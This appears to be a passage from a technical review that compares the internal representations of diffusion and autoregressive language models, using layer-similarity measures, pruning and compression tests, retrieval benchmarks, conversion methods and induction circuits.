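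Removing more weights from LLaDA's early layers than from its later ones gave 8.4% higher accuracy than the reverse, whereas for Llama it gave 8.4% lower accuracy. The one clear exception was that with 70% of the weights removed, LLaDA did better on question answering when the later layers lost more. Conzelmann and colleagues suspect that removing so many weights begins to damage the ones connected to channel 3848. With half the weights removed, LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy was almost double Llama's, although it was lower than Llama's before any were removed.

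The compression and layer-skipping tests both indicate that LLaDA depends less on the exact computation in its early layers than an autoregressive model does. Both tests measure accuracy, so an inflated similarity score cannot explain their results.

### A matched pair with 160 million parameters

LLaDA and Llama 3.1 differ in training text as well as objective, so Conzelmann and colleagues trained a smaller model on each objective under the same conditions. Both models use the architecture of Pythia-160M, a small autoregressive transformer, and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text in the same order. The diffusion model differs in its masked objective and bidirectional attention. Its mask symbol is an otherwise unused vocabulary entry, so the two models are also the same size.

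They then averaged the cosine similarities among the first four layers and among the last four. Each average covers 16 values, four of which compare a layer with itself and are always 1, so the table also gives the averages without those four.

| Model | First four layers | Last four layers | First four, without self-comparisons | Last four, without self-comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 | 0.836 | 0.716 |
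| Autoregressive | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.772 |

The diffusion model's early layers are more similar to one another than its late layers are, as in LLaDA. In the autoregressive model, the late layers are slightly more similar, as in Llama. Neither small model has an outlier channel like 3848. Conzelmann and colleagues expected this, because earlier work found such outliers only in models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters. The similarity between early layers in the small diffusion model must then have another source, which supports the view that LLaDA's remaining redundancy is real.

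The other results also mostly hold. The diffusion model's early layers have lower Hill values than the autoregressive model's, and it loses less accuracy under compression. It does best when pruning removes more weights from the early layers, while the autoregressive model does best when pruning removes more from the late layers. The autoregressive model performs similarly under every schedule until about 40% of its weights are zero. The diffusion model is less accurate before compression. It overtakes the autoregressive model when both have very few bits per weight, but only roughly matches it when most of the weights are zero.

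This experiment controls for more variables than any comparison of LLaDA with an existing autoregressive model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* concludes in its conference abstract that the experiment isolates the diffusion objective as the cause. This conclusion is slightly too strong because the attention mask changed along with the objective. A third model, trained on masked prediction with causal attention, would separate the effects of the two changes.

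It is also unclear how much the similarities would vary between random seeds. Conzelmann and colleagues trained with three learning rates but did not repeat a run with a different seed, and the table has one value per cell. A gap of 0.06 between the models' early layers could be large or small compared with that variation. The reversal between early and late layers, along with the matching compression results, makes chance a less likely explanation.

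### How LLaDA's states change with depth

Linear CKA subtracts each channel's mean before comparing states, so a constant channel affects it less than it affects cosine similarity. Channel 3848 would have no effect on CKA if its value were the same for every token, but if it varied by a few percent around a very large mean, that variation could still outweigh the other channels.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, published CKA scores between all layers of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, using states from its answers to ten GSM8K problems. The scores were high for nearby layers and fell as the layers got further apart, which suggests that the arrangement of the token states keeps changing through the network. But their cosine similarities between all pairs of layers showed the same gradual change, so we can't tell from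 the CKA scores how much channel 3848 had inflated the cosines. They computed CKA only within LLaDA, so there are no autoregressive scores to compare with.

In LLaDA, the states of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.930. The change from the embeddings to the first layer was much larger than the others, and the first attention step was unusually important. LLaDA's output layer predicted the final tokens poorly when applied to the states of early layers and much better when applied to those of late layers. The layers in between therefore contribute to the prediction, even if each one changes the state only a little.

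Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing blocks of layers. With all its layers, LLaDA solved seven of the ten problems.

| Layers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 70% |
| one layer, average over all positions | 60.9% |
| two consecutive layers, average | 48.8% |
| four consecutive layers, average | 28.8% |
| layers 1 to 4 | 0% |
| layers 15 to 18 | 30% |
| layers 29 to 32 | 10% |

They conclude that the layers are not redundant and that the computation is spread over many of them. This can be reconciled with the results of Goel and colleagues, who removed six mostly early layers with little loss in performance, because they chose the layers that changed the state's direction least and kept the neighbours of each one. Their rule would be unlikely to select the first layer, where the change is large, while removing layers 1 to 4 always takes it out. If one of those four layers also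 creates the large value in channel 3848, losing that value could by itself explain the drop to 0%.

LLaDA can do without some individual early layers, but not without its early processing as a whole. The test used only ten problems, so each answer changes the accuracy by ten percentage points, and the differences between the blocks in the table are rough estimates.

The study also found that LLaDA's last hidden states change little between denoising steps, with cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. LLaDA normally discards these states and passes only the tokens to the next step. Zhong and colleagues added a small attention module that gives the first layer access to the previous step's last hidden states, then fine-tuned the model. The base model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 64.75% to 79.23%, compared with 71.34% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The instruction-tuned model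 barely benefited from the module, scoring 83.47% with it and 83.24% with ordinary fine-tuning. At least in the base model, the hidden states seem to contain useful information that the chosen tokens lack.

### What different depth profiles leave open

Two models can represent inputs alike even if their depth profiles are very different, and having the same profile doesn't guarantee that they do. Three small two-layer models show both cases.

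In model A, four inputs have the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) after the first layer. The second layer rotates each state by 90 degrees, so the cosine similarity between the layers is 0 for every input. Model B is the same, except that each state has an extra channel with the value 100. Model C has the same states and rotation as A, but with the second and third inputs swapped.

| Models compared | Cosine between layers in each | CKA between the models |
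|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 and 0.9999 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

A and B arrange the inputs identically in both layers, although their profiles differ. A and C have similar profiles but differ in which inputs are opposites, and their CKA of 0.5 is lower than the average of 2/3 for randomly shuffled inputs.

The profiles of real models are just as ambiguous. A plateau in the early layers could mean that LLaDA develops the same representations as Llama 3 but in later layers, so that its layer 16 resembles Llama 3's layer 6, or that it develops different ones.

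Comparing every layer of LLaDA with every layer of Llama 3 by CKA could show whether LLaDA represents text differently or only starts changing its representation at a later layer. If it only starts later, its layers after the plateau should each match some earlier layer of Llama, in the same order. If it represents text differently, its middle layers should match poorly with every layer of Llama. The comparison would also test the plateau, because if layers 2 to 13 hold almost the same representation, they should all match the same few layers of Llama.

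Rulli and colleagues found different profiles with a similar arrangement in two models, LLaDA and Dream, although both are diffusion models. They averaged each layer's hidden states at each stage of denoising. These averages point in more similar directions from layer to layer in LLaDA than in Dream. But when projected onto two dimensions, the averages follow a parabola in both models as denoising proceeds, so the stages are arranged in a similar way.

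### The missing direct comparison

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) makes the closest direct comparison, between causal language models and bidirectional encoders that are not diffusion models. In the middle layers, attention type predicted CKA similarity better than the model's developer or the origin of its training data did. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap was inconclusive. If the same holds for diffusion models, LLaDA should be less similar to Llama 3 than Llama 3 is to Qwen2.5. But encoders also have a different training objective from causal models, so the result does not separate the effect of attention from that of the objective either.

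Suitable models for a direct test already exist. The two 160-million-parameter models share a tokenizer and training text. Vicentino has also released checkpoints from a smaller experiment, in which both models have 12 layers and a width of 768. That pair is less suitable because the diffusion model has more parameters and was still improving when training ended. Of 1,000 stories from Vicentino's autoregressive model, 99.8% begin with "Once", while the diffusion model often starts in the middle of a scene. Different sampler settings may explain some of this, but the models probably also make different predictions.

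### Hidden states as text encoders

Another way to compare models is to use their hidden states for search. A text encoder turns each query and passage into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A good score means that related texts have vectors close to each other.

In *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared Dream, a diffusion model, with three autoregressive models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. They represented each text by the average of its last-layer hidden states and fine-tuned every model to bring the representations of matching texts closer together. Dream's advantage was largest on long documents, where it scored 62.2 on average, against 52.8 for Qwen2.5. On standard tasks with shorter texts, it did about as well as the autoregressive models.

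Bidirectional attention seems important here. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to later tokens at test time, Dream's score for finding questions that use the same theorem fell from 48.3 to 0.7. The score for Mistral, which they had also fine-tuned with bidirectional attention, fell from 33.7 to 9.6. Dream's states therefore depend more on later words than Mistral's do, even though Dream's depth profile looks like Qwen2.5's. This is another reason not to equate similar profiles with similar representations.

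Zhang and colleagues did not test LLaDA, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared both pairs in *DiffRetriever*. They asked each model to summarise a text in one word. For the autoregressive models, they represented the text by the state that predicts this word, and for the diffusion models, by the state at a single masked position in the answer. They also tried averaging the diffusion models' states over the text. The table shows results on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place.

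| Model | Hidden state | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | predicts the summary word | 0.178 | 0.425 |
| LLaDA-8B | at the mask | 0.158 | 0.424 |
| LLaDA-8B | average over the text | 0.014 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | predicts the summary word | 0.100 | 0.419 |
| Dream-7B | at the mask | 0.086 | 0.424 |
| Dream-7B | average over the text | 0.034 | 0.405 |

Before fine-tuning, the choice of state affects the score more than the choice between LLaDA and Llama 3. LLaDA's score is 11 times higher using the state at the mask than using the average of its states over the text. Someone who compared only averaged states could wrongly conclude that LLaDA organises texts badly, because the useful information is at the mask, where the model makes its prediction.

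Dream's score at the mask may be too low for a similar reason. In these prompts, a closing quotation mark follows the single mask. Dream's outputs are shifted by one position, so if Wang, Yin and colleagues used its state at the mask itself, that state would correspond to the quotation mark rather than the summary word. With four masks for each query and 16 for each passage, Dream's score rose from 0.086 to 0.192. LLaDA has no such shift, and its score rose less, from 0.158 to 0.192, at its own best setting of four masks each. The shift is only a possible explanation for Dream's larger gain, because extra masks also give both models more vectors to match.

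After fine-tuning, all four models score between 0.419 and 0.425 when one hidden state represents each text, so the hidden states of native diffusion and autoregressive models can support search about equally well. Some of the similarity in scores must come from fine-tuning every model on the same queries and passages. On seven other datasets, the best version of LLaDA averaged 0.645 after fine-tuning, slightly below Llama 3 (0.655), Qwen2.5 (0.664) and Dream (0.671).

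Two models can have equal search scores but different neighbours. If one model ranks the right passage first for half of the queries and misses the others, and a second model does the reverse, both score 0.5 but disagree on every query. Counting how many of the top ten passages LLaDA and Llama 3 share for each query would measure their agreement directly. Wang, Yin and colleagues have already computed the rankings needed for this.

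## Diffusion models converted from autoregressive ones

Researchers have directly compared the hidden states of converted diffusion models with those of autoregressive models. But a converted model starts with the weights of an autoregressive model, so any similarity may come only from those weights. A forum post compared one converted model with a model closely related to its autoregressive original and found that the similarity dropped sharply at a single layer, though a few very large values may have caused this. Peng and colleagues trained converted models to keep their hidden states close to the original model's, and the converted models wrote better code as a result. They conclude that representations of language carry over from one generation order to another. But their training loss forces the states to be similar, so experiments that freeze most of the original model's weights support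 this conclusion better.

### How conversion works

Most conversions follow three steps:

1. Copy the parent's weights and tokenizer, and choose a vocabulary entry to serve as the mask symbol.
2. Open the attention mask, so that positions can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.
3. Hide random tokens in new training text and train the model to recover them.

The attention mask can open all at once or gradually. Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, remove the causal mask from every layer before training starts. *UNIFUSION*, which converts models to uniform rather than masked diffusion, opens it over $K$ updates. At update $k$, each connection to a later position is open with probability

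$$\gamma_k = \min(1,\; k/K).$$

"The key opened the old door" has 15 connections from a word to a later word. A quarter of the way through, about four of them are open, and each update opens a new random set. Bie and colleagues instead let tokens attend to one another within small blocks, then enlarge the blocks until the model denoises the whole text at once. *SDAR* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text divided into blocks of 4 to 64 tokens.

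| Converted model | Parent | Positions a token attends to | State that predicts a token | Tokens of diffusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | all | one position to the left | 580 billion |
| DiffuLLaMA | Llama 2 7B | all | one position to the left | 65 billion |
| SDAR | Qwen3 | own block and earlier blocks | same position | 30–50 billion |
| Peng and colleagues' models | Qwen3 | all | one position to the left | up to 50 billion |
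| BYOD-Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | all | same position | 0.1 billion |

Starting from an autoregressive parent's weights saves a lot of diffusion training. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports that a converted model reached a perplexity below 50 in 8,000 steps, not counting the parent's own training, while a native diffusion model needed about 350,000. This speedup does not show that the converted model's hidden states still resemble the parent's at the end of training.

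### Inherited similarity

Before diffusion training, the child is an exact copy of the parent. With the causal mask still in place, both produce the same hidden states for the same text, so their CKA is 1 at every layer and can only fall from there. Two models that start from different random weights begin near the chance level, so a high score after training would mean that training made them alike. A high score between a parent and its child, or a shared depth profile like that of Qwen2.5 and Dream, may only mean that diffusion training changed little.

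A low score is also ambiguous. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which compares circuits before and after conversion, notes that conversion changes the objective, the training data and the course of training together. One control would be to train a second copy of the parent on the same text for just as long, but with the next-token loss. Its similarity to the original parent would show how much the hidden states drift when the objective stays the same.

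### SDAR and a Qwen reasoning model

The forum post describes an attempt to transfer reasoning ability from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model. The diffusion model was a 4-billion-parameter SDAR model that started from the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, and the autoregressive model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the same family. To find where the two kinds of model diverge, the post compares their hidden states layer by layer using CKA.

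| Layers, counting from 0 | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.73–0.99 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 7–15 | 0.10–0.21 |
| 16–33 | 0.22–0.30 |
| 34–35 | 0.64–0.75 |

The similarity score falls from 0.89 to 0.07 between layers 5 and 6. The post interprets layer 6 as the point where the two models begin to compute differently, but the drop is suspiciously sharp. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the similarity can fall that far in one layer only if what layer 6 adds outweighs or cancels most of what was already there.

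Qwen3 models do add something that large at this layer. Massive activations are extreme values in a few channels at a few tokens, often hundreds of times larger than the values around them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, like the 4B model. They appear at layer 6, persist through the middle of the network and disappear at layers 34 and 35, the same layers where the forum post's CKA falls and recovers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they start at the same layer in the 4B and 8B models. In Qwen3-4B they were on the first token whatever the input.

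CKA ignores a channel that is constant across tokens, but not one that spikes at a single token. Suppose two models each have 100 token states of length 1, spread evenly over ten directions. Each model also has an extra channel that is zero for every token, except that one token may have a value of 100.

| The ordinary states | The value of 100 | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| identical | in neither model | 1 |
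| identical | in one model only | 0.035 |
| identical | in both, at different tokens | 0.0003 |
| unrelated | in both, at the same token | above 0.999 |

One token in a hundred can distort a similarity score enough to obscure a perfect match or make unrelated models look identical. The variance in real hidden states can be almost as unevenly distributed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had already shown that a few dimensions dominate similarity measures in older language models and respond strongly to the first position and to full stops.

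This would explain the collapse if SDAR's massive activations are at different tokens from Qwen's, or if conversion removed them. Nobody seems to have checked. The activations may have moved, because the first token in a causal model can attend only to itself, while in SDAR it can also attend to the rest of its block. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from attention sinks, tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention and often have massive activations. The sinks stay in place in autoregressive models but move between denoising steps in LLaDA and Dream. In Dream, they often start at the rightmost masked token and move left as the text fills in. However, Sun and colleagues showed that a model can have sinks without massive activations, so the two need not move together.

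The choice of models and inputs may also have lowered the scores. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and SDAR derive from the same model, but SDAR was not converted from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The post found that reasoning training had changed Qwen3-4B-Thinking's weights most in layers 14 to 23, by about 22%, so this training could explain some of the dissimilarity in the middle layers. The post does not report how many texts it used, which token positions it compared or how much of SDAR's input was masked. The high scores in the earliest layers suggest that both models received mostly the same visible tokens, since many mask symbols would have lowered the similarity there.

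Recomputing CKA without the tokens that have massive activations would test the outlier explanation. If layer 6 then scored about 0.8, the drop would be an artefact. Comparing SDAR with Qwen3-4B-Base, and the two Qwen models with each other, would separate the effects of conversion from those of reasoning training.

### Exchanging layers between SDAR and Qwen

The post's experiments also suggest that the models are more compatible at layer 6 than the CKA of 0.07 implies. SDAR solved only 6.25% of GSM8K problems when the weights of this layer were set to zero. It solved between 58% and 80%, depending on the run, when the layer was replaced with Qwen's, compared with about 88% with its original layer. The post takes the drop from 88% as evidence that the two models use the layer differently. But Qwen's layer restored most of the accuracy lost by zeroing SDAR's, which would be surprising if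 the two layers performed very different computations. The 6.25% probably comes from a test with 16 problems, but the gap is large even so.

The post also claims that autoregressive and diffusion models learn reasoning in unrelated directions. Its evidence is a cosine similarity of 0.001 between the weight changes from Qwen's reasoning training and those from fine-tuning SDAR on reasoning data. However, unrelated changes to billions of weights almost always have a cosine near zero, and the post compared a full training run with 300 steps of fine-tuning on different data. Two autoregressive models that learned reasoning from different data might score no higher.

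In another of the post's experiments, small modules were trained to make Qwen's activations more similar to SDAR's. CKA rose by 0.11 on average, but accuracy fell to zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still behaved almost identically. CKA between models can therefore change without a matching change in how similarly they behave.

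### Training a child to stay close to its parent

Peng and colleagues made similarity part of the training objective. Their method, REPR-ALIGN, pairs a frozen copy of a Qwen3 model (the teacher), which reads the clean text, with a second copy (the student), which reads the masked text and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\, i}\; \cos\!\big(h^{\text{student}}_{\ell,i},\, h^{\text{teacher}}_{\ell,i}\big).$$

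The first term is the usual loss on masked tokens. The second gives extra weight to masked tokens that the student already predicts with confidence. The third is lowest when the student's hidden states point in the same directions as the teacher's. It is averaged over positions $i$ and over all hidden states $\ell$, from the embeddings to the final layer. The weight $\lambda$ is 10. Cosine similarity is a reasonable choice here because the student's hidden states start in the same coordinate system as the teacher's.

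For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained child models with only the first two terms. The training data was code, and the main test was HumanEval, for which each model wrote ten programs per problem. Pass@1 is the average share of programs that work, and pass@10 is the share of problems with at least one working program.

| Model size | Pass@10 without alignment | Pass@10 with alignment |
|---|---|---|
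| 0.6 billion | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.1% | 40.5% |

The smaller model with alignment did as well as the larger one without it, and alignment made training up to four times faster. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gains amount to about 10 and 15 more problems solved. Both results improved, which is encouraging, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain because Peng and colleagues give no error bars and did not test significance over several seeds.

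They also varied one part of the method at a time. These scores appear to come from the 0.6B model.

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| Squared distance instead of cosine | 12.0% | 25.0% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 9.9% | 26.8% |
| $\lambda = 20$ | 11.3% | 29.3% |
| Lower third of the layers only | 11.3% | 25.0% |
| Middle third only | 15.7% | 31.1% |
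| Upper third only | 9.0% | 31.7% |

Alignment by squared distance did no better on pass@10 than no alignment. Peng and colleagues suggest that differences in the lengths of hidden states dominate the squared distance. Massive activations on the first token would be an extreme case. They interpret the results for $\lambda$ as a trade-off, in which a low weight makes too little use of the teacher and a high weight prevents the student from adapting to its new task.

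### Preservation or extra supervision

Peng and colleagues attribute the gains to the alignment loss, which preserves the autoregressive model's representations. They argue that these representations of language are already good, so the diffusion model only has to learn a new way of generating text.

Distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's predictions, could also explain much of the gain. Because the converted models keep the one-position shift, the final states of teacher and student at the same position are both used to predict the next token. Making these states similar therefore teaches the student the teacher's whole distribution over possible words, which contains more information than the one correct word in the text. This fits the result that aligning only the upper third of the layers gave the full gain in pass@10, while aligning only the lower third gave none. It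 is harder to explain why aligning only the middle third did just as well on pass@10 and much better than the upper third on pass@1, so the student probably learns more than the teacher's final predictions.

Depending on the position, the student can learn different things from the words that only the teacher receives. For example, the teacher might receive "The key opened the old door" while the student receives "The key opened the □ door".

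| Position | Teacher's state depends on | What alignment teaches the student |
|---|---|---|
| "opened" | The key opened | to keep the parent's state for a visible word |
| "the" before □ | The key opened the | the parent's prediction of the missing word |
| □ | The key opened the old | what the missing word is, and what the parent expects after it |

At "opened", the loss preserves the parent's representation in the sense Peng and colleagues intend. At the other two positions, it also gives the student information about missing words. The paper's appendix, unlike its main text, limits the loss to masked positions. It also mentions slicing the hidden states to fit the shift, so it is unclear whether "masked" means the position of □ or the one before it. If the experiments followed the appendix, the loss did little to directly train the student to preserve its states for visible words, which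 weakens the preservation explanation.

A teacher unrelated to the student would help separate the two explanations. *ELF-R* (2026) describes several uses of such teachers. REPA, a method from image generation, improves diffusion training by aligning noisy intermediate states with a separate frozen network's representations of clean images. Another project aligns a Portuguese masked diffusion model with pretrained text encoders. These students have no parent model whose representations they could preserve, so any benefit from alignment must come from the teacher's information. Running REPR-ALIGN with a teacher from another model family would show how much of the gain depends on inheritance. A second test would train the student only on the teacher's output probabilities. If this worked equally well, matching the hidden states would be unnecessary.

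Peng and colleagues also trained on code and tested only code generation, so their results provide little evidence about how the models represent grammar or word meaning in ordinary prose. Even on code, the results are uneven. Their 4B model solved 61.6% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, ahead of the larger models LLaDA (50.0%) and Dream (59.2%). On MBPP it solved 37.0%, the same as their 0.6B model and well below LLaDA (53.4%) and Dream (56.2%).

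### How much training conversion needs

If the converted model only has to learn a new way of generating text, it should not need much data. Peng and colleagues tested this by training on a random subset of 0.8 billion tokens instead of the full 50 billion, for the same number of steps. The model trained on the subset scored higher on both pass@1 and pass@10 than the one trained on the full data.

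This suggests that conversion does not require large amounts of new text, but it doesn't show that alignment is the reason, because both runs used alignment. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models tolerate repeated data, which might explain why the smaller dataset did so little harm, but not why it gave better results.

Kuiper and Bagheri needed even less data and used no alignment loss. They converted four models with at most 102.4 million tokens each, in three to four hours on a single GPU. Because conversion can work with little data even without alignment, a low data requirement is better evidence for the value of the parent's weights than for REPR-ALIGN in particular.

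### Reusing frozen weights

Freezing part of the parent tests whether its existing computations are still useful for diffusion. Peng and colleagues froze the embeddings, the output layer and all the feed-forward blocks of their 1.7B model, and trained only attention and normalisation. Training ran up to twice as fast, and pass@10 rose slightly. However, the alignment loss was still active and may have helped keep the hidden states in a form the frozen blocks could use.

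Kuiper and Bagheri removed that complication by freezing every weight of the parent and training only adapters, small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. In each attention step, the adapters change the queries, which help determine where a position attends, and the values, which determine what information it receives. They make up only 4 to 6% of the final parameters, but they can change attention a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, their rank is high enough to turn the value matrix into any other matrix of the same size. The feed-forward blocks, embeddings and output layer stay the same as in the parent.

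The table shows each parent's accuracy, followed by its child's. The average covers nine benchmarks.

| Parent | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.8 → 68.8 | 87.2 → 64.0 | 74.0 → 25.6 | 65.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.6 → 56.8 | 92.0 → 60.8 | 89.0 → 29.6 | 71.6 → 49.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.4 → 57.6 | 87.2 → 65.6 | 94.0 → 35.2 | 64.4 → 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 → 59.2 | 86.4 → 65.6 | 56.0 → 31.2 | 58.8 → 48.7 |

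LLaDA, a native diffusion model, averaged 51.9 on the same tests. The converted models come close to that score, although LLaDA's diffusion training used over 20,000 times as much text. The converted models also learned to use later words. They can fill in a masked word in an answer by copying it from further to the right, which a causal model cannot do.

The converted models kept most of the original models' factual knowledge but lost much of their ability in mathematics and programming. Their MMLU scores are probably slightly inflated, because the adapters' training data included questions from MMLU's training set. Some of the loss in programming comes from badly formed output. A converted Llama model with twice as much training wrote unparseable programs for 28% of a set of HumanEval problems. The converted models' open-ended writing was also worse, with a perplexity of 8.3 to 11.1 under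 a separate language model, compared with 2.2 to 3.0 for the originals.

These results are the best evidence that representations carry over between generation orders. The feed-forward blocks learned to process states that depend only on earlier words, yet they still work when the states also depend on later ones. No loss term forces the diffusion model's states to match the autoregressive model's, but freezing the blocks constrains those states indirectly, because the blocks can only work well if the new attention gives them inputs they can process. The experiments therefore show that a diffusion model can use an autoregressive model's representations, but not that it would develop similar ones by itself.

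Cheng and colleagues trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model with the same architecture, data and computing budget, then converted both into block diffusion models. The one that started from autoregressive weights performed consistently better. Next-token training evidently produced weights that were useful for diffusion, but the autoregressive model was also stronger before conversion, so the result does not show that the two original models had similar hidden states. Comparing those models directly would test for similarity that was not inherited, because neither started from the other's weights.

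Peng and colleagues' unaligned converted models could provide a simpler measurement, because nothing in their loss keeps their states close to the parent's. Measuring their similarity to the parent at each layer throughout training would show which representations survive conversion without that constraint. Repeating the measurement on a copy of the parent trained further on the same code with next-token prediction would show how much of any change comes from the switch to diffusion.

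## Circuits in the two kinds of model

Two models can compute the same hidden state in different ways. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The key opened the old door" twice, and the second "old" is missing. One model might copy "old" from the first sentence. Another might have learned in training that doors in such sentences are often old. Both predict "old", so their last hidden states could be very similar. The difference would appear only if someone changed the first sentence to "The key opened the red door". The first model would predict "red", and the second would still predict "old".

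A circuit is the set of attention heads and other components, with their connections, that carries out a particular computation. Two studies compare circuits across autoregressive and diffusion models. In small models trained from scratch, the diffusion models learned a two-directional version of a circuit well known from autoregressive models. In larger diffusion models converted from autoregressive ones, from under 2% to about 45% of the most important connections were also among the most important in the original model, depending on the task and the pair of models. An unknown part of that variation comes from the method.

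*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) describes models that behave alike but differ internally. Guo and Yuan showed five models some labelled sentences and asked them to label new ones. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time, whatever the sentence. Guo and Yuan applied the output layer to every layer's hidden states in three of the models. In Llama 3 and iLLaDA, preferences between labels emerged only in the last few layers. In LLaDA, the preference for "circle" was already large in the embeddings. LLaDA and iLLaDA are both native diffusion models, so in this case the training objective does not explain which models are alike internally.

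### How researchers locate a circuit

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each output in that sum counts as an edge. The 12-layer GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

Researchers use activation patching to find the edges that matter for a task. They write pairs of inputs that differ in one relevant detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (clean) and "The key on the cabinet" (corrupted). They then run the model on the clean input but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted input. If this makes the model less likely to continue with "are", the edge carried information about whether the subject was plural.

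A large model has too many edges to patch one by one, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching gives the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. If the edge carries 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of increase, the score is $(1-3)\times(-0.2) = 0.4$. Corrupting this edge should raise the loss by about 0.4. The estimate goes wrong when the loss is flat around the clean input but steep further away. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs.

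These scores only rank the edges, so researchers still have to decide how many to keep. Hanna and colleagues judge the choice by faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted inputs, and $m$ is the circuit's score. Suppose the score measures how much more strongly the model predicts "are" than "is". If the full model scores 0.6 on the clean input and −0.5 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a faithfulness of $1.0/1.1 \approx 0.91$. Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits can each share most of their nodes with a reference circuit and still differ in faithfulness.

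Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over other inputs, and zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Zeros can lie outside the range the model normally produces, so zero ablation may break the model even when the component is unimportant. Both kinds can underestimate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five heads most active in copying repeated text removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, depending on the model.

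### Induction in small matched models

Induction is the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier copy. In autoregressive models, two kinds of attention head do this together. For example, if the model has read "The key opened the old door" and later reaches "The key opened the" again, they help it predict "old".

1. At the first "old", a previous-token head in an early layer has recorded that the word before it was "the".
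2. At the second "the", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose previous word was "the".
3. It finds "old" and raises the probability of that word.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the link between these steps in Pythia 1B, an autoregressive model. Ablating eight previous-token heads lowered its accuracy on repeated random tokens from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%.

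A diffusion model cannot use this circuit unchanged. In step 2, the induction head uses the visible word "the" to determine what to look for. But a diffusion model like LLaDA predicts each missing word at a masked position, where the embedding is the same whatever the word is.

Catruna and Radoi studied how diffusion models get around this. They trained their matched models with one, two or three layers on educational web text, using three random seeds for each combination. The models had attention heads but no feed-forward blocks, which makes circuits easier to trace. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Knowledge of language can't help with random tokens, so a model can do well only by using the other copy. They scored each model by the gain in log probability from the repetition.

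One-layer models of both kinds gained almost nothing from a copy elsewhere in the text. In models with two or three layers, induction appeared abruptly after 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, a little earlier in the diffusion models. By the end of training, the two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when the copy came earlier in the text, which makes the correct token about 62 times as probable, and 4.07 nats when it came later. The second score doesn't apply to the autoregressive models because they cannot use later text.

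The diffusion models handle the missing query by first collecting information from the mask's neighbours. In "The key opened the □ door", one first-layer head copies information about "the" to the masked position, and another copies information about "door". The same two heads copy the same information to the position of "old" in the complete sentence. Induction heads in the second layer then match the two positions and copy "old" to the mask.

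| | Standard autoregressive circuit | Diffusion circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Position that makes the prediction | the word before the missing one | the mask |
| What the induction head searches with | the visible word at that position | neighbouring words that first-layer heads copied to the mask |
| What identifies "old" as the match | the word before it | the word before it or the word after it |
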